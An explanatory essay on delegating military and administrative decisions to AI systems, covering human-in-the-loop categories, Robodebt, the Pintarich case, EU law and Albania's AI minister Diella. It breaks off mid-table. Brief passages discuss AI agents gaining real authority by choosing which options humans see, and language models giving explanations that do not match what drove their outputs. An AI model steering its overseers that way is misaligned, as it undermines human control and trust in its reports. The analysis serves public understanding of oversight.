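# Delegating military and institutional decisions to AI systems under treaty constraints

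## What it means to delegate a government decision to an AI system

Delegating a government decision to an AI system means letting the system decide, in law or in practice, a matter that an official would otherwise decide. Governments have always delegated decisions, as when legislatures create expert agencies, ministers rely on civil servants, and generals rely on their staffs. Software now does some of this work in welfare offices, public purchasing and war. AI agents, which are AI systems that take instructions in ordinary language and carry out multi-step tasks with little further direction, could take on much larger functions. Whether a government can delegate those functions lawfully and safely depends partly on what the system follows, such as an officer's orders, a constitution or a treaty, and on who can check or overrule it.

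### Degrees of delegation

Suppose an infantry unit asks for a strike on a building it believes is an enemy command post. An AI system can be involved in that decision in several ways.

An AI system can take on more or less of a military decision, such as whether to strike a building. With the least delegation, it only supplies information. It combines drone video, intercepted radio traffic and old maps, and reports that eleven people have entered the building since morning. An officer reads this along with her other information and decides. The system can also recommend a strike, ranking the building above other possible targets and proposing a weapon and an hour, and the officer approves or refuses. This is usually called decision support, since a human still formally decides. With more delegation, the system acts unless vetoed, launching the strike after ninety seconds if the officer does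 nothing. With full delegation, a commander switches the system on over a district, and it selects and attacks the building without any person having considered that building.

The largest step in delegation is from letting a system recommend an action to letting it act unless a human vetoes it. A strike on a building would then go ahead even if nobody at headquarters responded. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, similarly treats the right to execute as a separate responsibility because it changes the speed, scope and reversibility of what follows and removes a chance for review beforehand.

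The degree of delegation is separate from the range of decisions a system may make. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, distinguishes an agent's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them in practice). A gun that shoots down incoming rockets has great autonomy but very little authority. A planning agent that drafts a whole campaign but waits for a signature at every step has wide authority and very little autonomy, yet it may well matter more than the gun.

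### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the same range by the human's role. A human in the loop, like the officer who approves the strike, must approve each action before the system takes it. A human on the loop, like the officer with ninety seconds to cancel the strike, can only intervene to stop an action. A human out of the loop has no part in the action.

The Pentagon uses different terms. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that US policy counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so "autonomous" covers systems with a human either on or out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only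 targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates this category with a human in the loop, but gives an example where the boundary is unclear. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval still allows the swarm to hunt the tanks individually.

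A veto can also be nominal. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its area. The entry classes the human as out of the loop rather than on it, even though the commander can turn the gun off, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself and no human can monitor and react at its speed.

The hardware also does not determine the degree of delegation. The defence company Anduril makes the Altius drone, which can carry out an entire mission by itself, and has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision on each target. A change in standing orders could move the same drone from one category to another.

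The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, which would have little purpose if a human had to approve every shot. The text therefore supports Horowitz (2025), who wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. A statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claims that the directive has always kept a human operator in the loop. Many diplomats and campaigners prefer the stricter, and disputed, phrase "meaningful human control", under which humans must understand, limit and be able to stop a weapon's use of force.

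### Formal authority and practical control

An officer who signs a strike order has formal authority over it, but she may have little control if an AI system chose the three buildings she was shown as possible targets. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal from real authority in 1997, arguing that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, whatever the organisation chart shows. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by choosing which options to present and how to frame the trade-offs, even where managers keep the final signature.

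AI agents make the problem more acute because they can now do much of the preparatory work. An agent built around a large language model can take a goal in plain words, such as finding which of several trucks carries a hostage, then break it into steps, direct sensors and weigh conflicting reports. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, cites the January 2026 strategy in which the Pentagon promises such agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out attacks. It is unclear from public evidence how far militaries have fielded them.

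Davidovic, a philosopher, argues that a human signature at the end of such a process is nearly meaningless. Her test is whether human judgment helps explain why this target was hit rather than another. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police withheld his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police's omission explains the charge. An agent that merges battlefield data plays the same role as the police because it decides what to look for, what counts as noise and when to ask a human.

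Commanders have always relied on staff officers who filter what they see, and nobody concludes that the commanders' judgment is empty. But a commander can question a staff officer, who must answer for what he left out. With an AI agent, much depends on whether people can reconstruct what it discarded, and do so in time. Davidovic doubts they can, since she expects any real-time monitor of such an agent to be another AI system that does its own interpreting. She limits her claim to agents of this kind and accepts that human review can reduce the risks of simpler tools, such as software that recognises objects.

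According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, approval also requires a reviewer with adequate information, competence, time and a real ability to refuse. An officer who must clear 200 requests in an eight-hour shift has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the management term "span of control" for the number of agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, lowers that number further.

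Civil rules have the same gap. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, civil penalties or denials of benefits. An official who approves every output may comply with this rule without affecting any decision. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revision with a better test, which requires human oversight when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. The revision also lets the department's chief AI officer waive the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions on certain uses, if the exception complies with law and governmentwide policy.

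### What a system can follow

The strike example has so far left out the alignment target, which is whatever the system's makers build it to follow. Several targets are possible, and each leaves some questions unanswered.

The simplest approach is to design the agent to follow instructions, so that it attacks the building if the officer orders it to. This doesn't settle what the agent does when the order is unlawful, when two officers disagree, or when the order is too general to execute. The last case is common. Davidovic gives the example of an order to maintain air superiority over a sector. An agent would have to break this order into sub-goals for surveillance, identification and interception, then reorder those sub-goals as new aircraft appear. The agent would then be supplying much of the order's content.

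An agent that pursues public goals, such as protecting the population, is not bound to any one official's wishes. But when destroying a building would protect the troops and endanger the residents, somebody has to decide how much weight each goal gets.

The word "constitution" can mean two different things. The constitution of a state is its highest law. It divides power among public bodies and protects rights. Courts usually interpret it, and amending it usually requires a special procedure. It seldom covers operational details, and no clause of the US Constitution settles whether to hit a particular building. A model constitution is a developer's document of values and rules used to train an AI model. It may directly address how a system should handle a dangerous request, but a company wrote it and can rewrite it, and no electorate consented to it. It also doesn't settle what happens when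 the company and a government disagree.

Enacted law is detailed and has public authority. A law-following AI would serve its principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts, but refuse actions that break the law. But statutes conflict and leave wide discretion, and lawyers disagree in good faith about what they mean. A treaty-following AI would refuse actions that breach a designated treaty. It faces the same problem of interpretation, and the parties may also read the text differently and have no shared court to settle the dispute.

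Economists who study contracts argue that nobody can write down every contingency in advance, so outcomes depend on who has the right to decide whatever the text leaves out. *Behavioural feasible set* applies this argument to AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is an example. It requires military and intelligence AI to be "steerable", meaning able to pursue a given set of objectives, and to operate in accordance with law, policy and guidance. It does not state what the software should do when an instruction conflicts with the law, and instead makes commanders and agency heads responsible for legal compliance. Specifying the desired behaviour on paper also does not guarantee that training will produce a system that follows it.

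### Treaties and the law of armed conflict

A treaty is an agreement, normally written, between states or international organisations under international law. It binds only the parties that consented to it, usually by ratification, and they must carry it out in good faith. A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. Software cannot be a party to a treaty. When an AI agent does something that a treaty forbids, lawyers must first determine attribution, which is whether the act legally counts as the act of a state. Customary law, which develops from the settled practice of states, also binds nearly all of them. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol that sets out the modern targeting rules, but it accepts the core of those rules as customary law.

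Those rules belong to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It already applies to autonomous weapons, as A News explained in a report on the Geneva talks, although states have not agreed on a treaty specific to them. Its three main duties all bear on the building:

- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. Is this a command post or a block of flats?
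- Proportionality: even if it is a command post, attackers must not strike if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to spare civilians. That includes verifying the target, choosing the weapon and hour with care, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

Better sensors may help with distinction, which means telling civilians from combatants. Proportionality is harder to automate because it requires weighing lives against military advantage, and the law gives no formula for comparing them.

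### Why governments delegate, and what worries people

Speed is the reason soldiers most readily give for delegating decisions to AI. Davidovic describes data processing as a central bottleneck on the battlefield, where drones, satellites and intercepts produce more data than staffs can read. This is also a problem of scale, and welfare and tax offices face a similar one. Cost is another reason. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported a US shift towards cheaper autonomous systems, and an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. The estimate does not separate piloted drones from those that select their own targets, so it supports the case for cheap unmanned weapons more than the case for delegation. Autowarcom is still a plan, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through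 Project Agincourt* gives a target date of October 2027.

Consistency appeals more to civil administrators. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and notes that people can sometimes correct a faulty algorithm more easily than a faulty official. The last reason to delegate is fear of rivals. The White House memorandum describes competitors who deploy military AI with little regard for human oversight, and cites this as a reason to move faster. Each side can make that argument about the other, which is one reason for wanting a treaty.

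One concern is error. Because software is consistent, a single flaw repeats in every case it handles. Safeguards also lag. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six of the projects had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines had also filled only three of its ten posts.

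The second worry is lost accountability. *Warfare* suggests that the operator who switched the weapon on is a better candidate for blame than the weapon, but concedes that this may be unfair when the weapon behaves unpredictably. Another danger is concentrated power. An army or a benefits office needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse or leak, and replacing them with software leaves fewer people able to obstruct a bad order. Suppliers may gain power too, so the White House memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or alter a system on which US forces depend. This protects soldiers from being cut off during a war, but also removes one outside check on the government.

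Reversal is also difficult. Nobody can undo a strike, and although an institution can in principle take back a function, this is hard once the staff who knew how to perform it have left. The Pentagon's directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, but that requirement doesn't address dependence on the weapon.

Caputo compares AI systems to administrative agencies, which know more than the legislature that created them and may drift from its purposes. US law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and to be explicit when delegating questions of major importance. Courts that cannot judge the technical merits of a decision can still check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons. Caputo would apply these rules to AI, and suggests keeping some matters, perhaps including military autonomy, under human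 design or close human direction. Requiring true reasons may not work as well for AI, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation that does not match what drove its output. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting models will eventually give better assurance than courts get from human agencies.

His comparison is useful even so, because it directs attention to the arrangements around a system as well as its abilities. Four questions bring those arrangements out in any case of delegation:

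1. Who sets the limits? For the strike it could be a legislature, a defence ministry, the company that trained the model, or the states that negotiated a treaty.
2. Who can check them? Checking takes access to the system and its records, and enough expertise to understand both.
3. Who can take the power back? A legal right to do so is worth little without a working off switch and people who can still do the job.
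4. Who answers for harm? If the building turns out to have been a block of flats, the residents need a person or a state that must explain, compensate or stand trial.

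## Automated welfare debts in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a one-line formula to tell hundreds of thousands of people on welfare that they owed it money. Many owed less than the letters claimed, or nothing. Australians call the scheme Robodebt. It was a form of delegation, because the software settled the legal question of whether each person owed a debt unless that person proved it wrong. It was not AI in the modern sense, since nobody trained a model. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later reconstructed how this happened.

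### How the formula produced debts

Australia's working-age benefits depend by law on a recipient's income in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings for each fortnight to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The department also had annual pay figures from the tax office and wanted to use them to find people who had underreported their earnings.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, describes how the debts were calculated. The software divided a person's pay for the tax year by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight. If this average was higher than the earnings the person had reported, the department inferred that they had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded repayment of the part of the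 benefit it attributed to the missing income.

A hypothetical woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims a benefit only in the second half of the year and truthfully reports no income. The software averages her annual pay of A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so each of her 13 reports looks A$1,000 too low. In this example, which uses round numbers instead of the real rates, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. If she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been due only A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, although she received exactly what the law allowed.

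The formula flagged the difference Y/26 − r whenever it was positive, where Y is annual pay and r is the pay reported for a given fortnight. For someone who reports her pay accurately, the difference is always zero if her pay is steady, but positive in some fortnights if her pay varies, because the average of unequal amounts is higher than the lowest of them. She is also most likely to need a benefit in those fortnights. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, noted in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

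The department made the formula's errors matter more by shifting the burden of proof to recipients instead of investigating. Recipients had to rebut the formula's inference about pay from as far back as 2010–11, which could mean finding payslips from an employer that no longer existed. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), about 60% of the people in a 2015 pilot did not respond at all, far more than the welfare department had assumed. It treated people who did not respond, including those who had moved house or never opened the letter, as having failed to disprove the debt.

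### Why the debts were unlawful

The law permitted income averaging in limited circumstances. Before Robodebt, officials rarely used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence, such as confirmation that her pay had been steady. Under Robodebt, the average alone was enough to establish a debt. The Royal Commission found that this did not comply with the method of calculating income in the Social Security Act 1991.

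The scheme also lacked proof that the debts existed, since a debt requires an overpayment and an annual average cannot show one. Some debts also carried a penalty, which required a finding that the recipient had broken the law by failing to report a change. Extracts from the report published by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia describe internal legal advice in which the failure to report was apparently inferred from the averaged debt itself. The Royal Commission called this an "extraordinary assumption".

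The department had evidence of the inaccuracy before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed. Some of the people affected may still have owed money, but a different amount. The department later publicised that about 80% of the initial letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics turned this into a "20 per cent error rate". Neither the 80% nor the 20% figure measures accuracy, because the process under criticism also determined whether there was a debt.

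### How the scheme survived legal warnings

Human Services ran the payments, but a second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and legislation. In June 2014, Human Services staff who were not lawyers wrote a minute proposing the averaging scheme and asserting that legislation was no barrier. They relied on a section that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. Social Services asked its own lawyers, who advised in November that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". A former official who received the advice told the Royal Commission that it was "black and white", SBS reported, though its wording is less firm than that. LSJ, the journal of the New South Wales law society, reported that there is no evidence anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

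Social Services objected again in January 2015, and this time Human Services received the objection. Its officials responded by deleting the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from the draft brief for the minister, Scott Morrison. The version he signed in February mentioned a need for new legislation but did not make the reason obvious. The submission that went to Cabinet's budget committee in March left out averaging and said the department would not change how it assessed income. The Royal Commission found that this was likely to mislead Cabinet members who did not know the proposal's history, and that Morrison allowed it by failing to ask an obvious question about the contradiction.

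By the end of 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, LSJ reported, and public criticism was intense. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The department had never obtained advice on averaging as the scheme used it. The Royal Commission found that the department's permanent head had the request stopped for fear that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against agencies, might learn that the scheme was unlawful.

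The Ombudsman had opened his own investigation. Social Services gave his office the 2014 advice but falsely said it concerned an earlier, different proposal. Officials withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have exposed the falsehood. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law, and it continued for more than two years. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the report, the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme late that year.

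Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that automation bias, along with people's dislike of uncertainty, was one of many reasons so many officials went along with the scheme. This may explain some of the junior staff's trust in the output, but it explains much less about the senior officials, several of whom knew of the legal problem. The Royal Commission's evidence suggests that the budget influenced them, because the government had promised savings that it could not achieve without averaging.

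Some staff objected, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer. She told her supervisors in 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly, and she emailed the head of the department in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that the head did not engage with her concerns.

### What it cost and who paid

Reports of the scheme's size differ partly because they count different things. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government collected less than half of that, over A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A statement in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide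 after the department alleged that they owed debts.

The government settled a first class action in 2020. It agreed to refund about A$720 million, drop a further A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, as TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reported. The claimants went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence they had not had when they settled.

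The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, as part of a package of A$548.5 million. It puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That total probably includes the debts themselves, because TRT World's figure for them (A$1.76 billion), the first compensation payment and the second settlement add up to A$2.42 billion. If so, much of the cost would be money the government never had a right to.

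The litigation has not quite finished, because the company that funded the class action appealed in August 2026 over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). The government plans a law to exempt the new payments from tax and from welfare income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Without an exemption, the compensation might count as income and reduce the victims' benefits.

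Individuals have faced much lighter consequences than the state. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people, who included Morrison and the former head of Human Services.

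### Which lessons apply to AI

Anyone could check Robodebt's formula by hand, and government lawyers identified the legal defect before the scheme started. The scheme therefore went wrong without the opacity that people commonly worry about in AI. An explainable system is not enough if the people who understand the explanation can keep it from those with the power to act on it. The Ombudsman had a right to investigate, but he relied on the departments under investigation to tell him what their legal advice meant.

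The case also shows a limit of human review. Robodebt began in July 2015 as a manual programme, and the online system went live a year later. After the outcry, the minister restored a manual step before any debt based on averaging. Staff in both periods applied the same unlawful rule, so their involvement could not make the debts lawful. Full automation increased their volume. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that the aim was to make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as the department usually made in a year, and that the Royal Commission considered the removal of human intervention "a key factor in the harm".

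At that volume, the government spends almost nothing on each accusation, while a recipient needs days of work to rebut one. More capable AI would reduce the government's expense further, making it even more important who bears the burden of proof. Building legal compliance into the software would not have fully solved the problem either, because even AI agents built to refuse unlawful orders need someone to give them a correct account of the law, and the officials who designed this scheme had misread it.

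Because Robodebt used a fixed formula, the government could identify and refund every debt that depended on it. A trained model may make errors that follow no stated rule, and these would be harder to find and reverse. But Robodebt is weak evidence against automation as such. With pay records for each fortnight, the same software would have compared income over the same periods. An AI agent that could read old payslips might even have done the work that the department pushed onto recipients.

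### Whether a machine's output is a decision

Courts review decisions, so when a government letter is wrong and the official responsible never meant to send what it contains, a judge may first have to settle whether anybody made a decision. This problem arose in the Federal Court of Australia in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer with legal authority to do so spoke to both men, then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated and sent a letter that the officer had not read. The office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which included estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The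 office later told him that the letter was a mistake, and it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, cleared the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that they required a valid decision to have both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but no officer had reached a conclusion about the interest. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018), so the ruling stands.

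The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He compared the officer to one who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. Nobody would doubt that the signed letter bound the agency. He thought it artificial for the tax office to disown one part of its letter while relying on the payment deadline in another. The majority's rule would also let an agency escape any inconvenient letter by pointing to what its officer had privately intended. Kerr doubted the majority's expectation that such cases would be rare, since departments already rely on automated systems for bulk decisions, and he argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

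The majority's approach protects the public from losing money to a badly worded template, but the law has another remedy. In some circumstances, an agency can treat a seriously flawed decision as having no legal effect and make it again. Kerr noted that the tax office had chosen not to argue this.

The court did not rule on fully automated systems, because the case involved an officer, who had meant to do something else. Its reasoning could still cause problems for such systems. Australia's main statute on judicial review lets people challenge "decisions". If a decision requires a mental process, someone refused a benefit by a computer may have less recourse than someone refused by a clerk. AI systems given public office, such as Albania's AI minister, would raise the same difficulty. *Deliberation and automation*, a law article on the case, argues for a flexible and modern reading of "decision".

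Parliaments can avoid the problem by statute. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 similarly lets the department head arrange for a program to make decisions, which the law then treats as the department head's. The welfare system therefore had such a rule throughout Robodebt. The rule settles who made a decision, and therefore whom to sue, but it does not remove the need for evidence. A debt raised without proof was still unlawful when the law treated it as the department head's decision.

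### The rules for such a system now

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear path to review, plain-language notice that a computer is deciding, and publication of the underlying rules for experts to examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The government accepted both proposals in November 2023, according to UTS (2023). An April 2026 opinion article in The New Daily (2026) said the government had implemented neither. It also said that reviewers of some newer assessment systems can only order the system to reassess the case. If so, they have less power than the officials who checked Robodebt debts. Terry Carney is more positive in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He expects the reforms made or planned since the scandal to protect individual rights better, but to do little about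 the structural causes of harm.

European law goes further and would apply to a similar scheme in an EU country. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The article covers any automated processing of personal data, even by a simple formula.

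Whether the right applies then depends on the word "solely", which also lets US homeland security staff comply with their rule by approving every output. The EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the right this way in December 2023, when it held in the SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. But a national law can still authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and Article 23 lets states restrict the right, where necessary and proportionate, for aims that include social security. A government with a parliamentary majority could therefore legalise a good deal of automated debt collection, but it would have to do so openly, which Robodebt's designers avoided.

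The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates the system as well as the decision. Its "high-risk" category includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and design for human oversight, which includes enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A public body that uses such a system must assess the effect on fundamental rights, tell those affected and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene. Those affected can then demand an explanation of the decision.

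These duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for high-risk uses of this kind. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Robodebt would probably fall outside the EU AI Act, because the Act defines AI by its capacity to infer how to generate outputs and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A welfare agency could therefore face lighter duties for using a crude formula than for using a more accurate trained model.

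In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence obliges parties to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whom a system significantly affects must get enough information to contest its decisions. Non-European states can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory had ratified it by September 2025.

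### Exclusions for defence and national security

All three instruments exempt some military and intelligence activities, though not to the same extent. The GDPR's exclusions are the narrowest. It does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, for which its preamble gives national security as the example, or to what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy. The Court of Justice reads the first exclusion strictly. An activity must aim to safeguard national security or belong to the same category, and does not qualify just because a state body carries it out. A defence ministry that used software to decide its clerks' sick pay would probably still have to comply with the GDPR.

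The AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a contractor runs them. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers an army's planning agent when it schedules civilian disaster relief. The same article also preserves member states' powers over national security.

A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. The convention excludes defence without these conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Neither the convention nor the AI Act would therefore limit an officer in a European army who lets an AI system choose a building to strike. The AI Act's preamble describes public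 international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

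## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella. He said it would take charge of public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods, works and services. Robodebt's software determined people's debts without having an official title, whereas Diella has the title of minister but its role in procurement was still under development a year after the announcement.

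### What the decrees established

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for official documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built the assistant and runs it along with much of the state's other digital infrastructure. Diella uses OpenAI's language models through Microsoft's cloud service, and AKSHI wrote the scripts that steer its responses.

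President Bajram Begaj issued two decrees that mention Diella. The first, of 12 September 2025, appointed Rama as prime minister and, according to AI World, made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The second, of 15 September, appointed his cabinet. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella is not among the 16 cabinet members the president approved. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he did not describe the role as a ministerial post, according to Newsday (2025). However, the government's website, quoted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, calls Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

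Legal responsibility therefore rests with Rama, and the clause gives Diella no powers of its own. Rama presented the system to parliament on 18 September. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that he gave the avatar part of his speaking time, on the grounds that the decree made Diella one of his responsibilities. Opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate on the government's programme.

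The first lawsuit over harm from Diella also targets people and institutions. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice AKSHI used for the avatar, is seeking €1 million from the government and Rama. She says she agreed to appear as the portal's assistant, not as a minister. According to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue.

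### What Diella was meant to decide, and what it does

Rama has described the AI's role in procurement in two incompatible ways, as full delegation and as decision support. Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025) reported that in September 2025 he said the AI would be entrusted with all decisions on public tenders, which would make them "100 per cent corruption-free". But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data, not final decisions.

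The powers Diella has exercised are much smaller than either. The government's website lists 972,000 interactions up to September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital stamp. Many people used the assistant, but the portal's existing software generated the documents, so these figures are not evidence that Diella decided anything. In October 2025 DW found no evidence of a real decision-making role, and Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, told it that Diella was "just a chatbot". Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which relays a New York Times report from January 2026, says that the system would soon gather bids for public contracts and assess which bidder was best qualified. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the tender role was still in development eight months later, with its technical specifications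 barely in draft.

Albania's Constitutional Court has since described Diella as a tool for processing data in procurement. The judges were interpreting the decrees, so their description is poor evidence that Diella has handled an actual tender. Rama may also have changed his emphasis. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported that at the United Nations in September 2026 he presented Diella as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

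### Whether honest software makes honest tenders

Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins", where fair dealing is hard because everybody has personal connections. He argues that technology cannot be swayed by friendship, invitations to coffee or fear of reprisals. The European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030, has made progress against corruption a central condition of membership.

The argument works well for routine services. An official who controls a queue for certificates can take money to move someone up it, and an online application removes that opportunity. Antena 3 reports that Diella's help with online applications ends an old system of bribes for quick documents and appointments. There is little to decide when the applicant is already entitled to the certificate, but in a tender somebody must first decide what the state wants and how much weight to give each quality.

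Suppose two firms bid to maintain a ministry's servers. Firm A asks for €1 million and earns 70 points out of 100 for quality. Firm B asks for €1.25 million and earns 90. The software gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and reduces the others in proportion, so B gets 80. It then adds the two scores according to their weights:

| Weight on price | Weight on quality | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
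|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 88 | 84 | A |
| 40% | 60% | 82 | 86 | B |

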